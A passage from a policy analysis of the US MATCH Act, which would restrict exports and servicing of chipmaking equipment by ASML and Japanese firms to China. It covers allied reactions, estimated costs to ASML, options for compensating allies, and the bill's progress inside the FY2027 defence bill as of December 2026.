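Other European governments back Jetten, partly because the same method could later be applied to their own companies. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on each other, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The EU would have some difficulty offering an alternative because its member states still decide their own licences.

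Japan also has a great deal at stake. IO+ lists Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron among the companies the bill could affect, and in 2024 Tokyo Electron earned a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML did. But common rules would at least stop American competitors from taking Tokyo Electron's Chinese customers. ASML has less to gain from common rules because it has no American rival in lithography.

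In July, when lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export control bills to the defence bill, Beijing denounced the American measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Allied companies have more to fear from the powers China gave itself in April to forbid compliance with foreign rules. If ASML stopped servicing a factory in Shanghai because of an American order, it could break Chinese law. A Dutch order might cause the same problem, but the Dutch government could then defend the decision as its own and choose the timing.

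### Who would pay

The researcher Sojun Park argues that Washington has to offset the unequal costs that its controls impose on allies. The costs to ASML could be large. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the bill threatened €5 billion to €7 billion of the company's sales in China, or 15 to 21 per cent of the €32.7 billion in products and services that ASML sold in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a higher figure, up to $9 billion.

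The actual loss could be much smaller. Morningstar said demand was strong enough for ASML to sell most of its China-bound machines elsewhere. Servicing revenue would be harder to replace, because it comes from machines already installed in China. Sales elsewhere also depend on the AI boom. If chipmakers outside China cut their orders, as some did in 2023, ASML would find it harder to replace its Chinese sales.

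The bill offers allies little in return for cooperating. It requires officials to tell Congress what additional incentives might encourage an ally to cooperate, but none of its three versions funds these incentives or promises better access to American technology. An ally's main reward would be avoiding American controls that do not yet apply to it. By contrast, when the United States asked Western Europe to restrict trade with the Soviet bloc in 1949, its aid to the region was worth more than three times as much as that trade.

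Compensation would be difficult to design. A payment to ASML would be hard to defend in Congress while the company was making large profits, and it would do nothing for a Dutch supplier that lost orders or a European carmaker hurt by Chinese retaliation. Washington could instead offer governments easier licensing for American chips and know-how, but many allies already have most of that. Pax Silica brings together several of the countries concerned, so they might use it to negotiate joint investments that spread the costs. However, its declaration does not link such benefits to export controls, and the MATCH Act's controls are separate from Pax Silica.

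### Where the bill stood on 9 December 2026

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran. House and Senate negotiators then had to agree on a common text. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the MATCH Act and two other export control bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months.

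Reports from the following week seem to contradict each other, mostly because Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, spoke before the negotiated text came out. On the morning of 8 December, IO+ reported that he thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text later that day. The House copy, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is time-stamped 5.30 p.m. That evening, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the text included all three bills.

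The negotiators may have changed the terms again since the June amendment, including its 240-day deadline.

The House Rules Committee was due to consider the defence bill on 9 December, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The Associated Press thought the vote could come that week. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a disputed measure included in this one has a good chance of becoming law. Techkoll also mentions concern that linking the bill to a temporary year-end budget could raise the risk of a government shutdown.

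The MATCH Act also benefited from anger about smuggled AI chips. On 8 December the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, had conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. The act covers chipmaking machines, not servers. But all three bills were now in one package, so a senator who wanted tougher rules on Nvidia would also have to vote for the deadline for the Netherlands and Japan.
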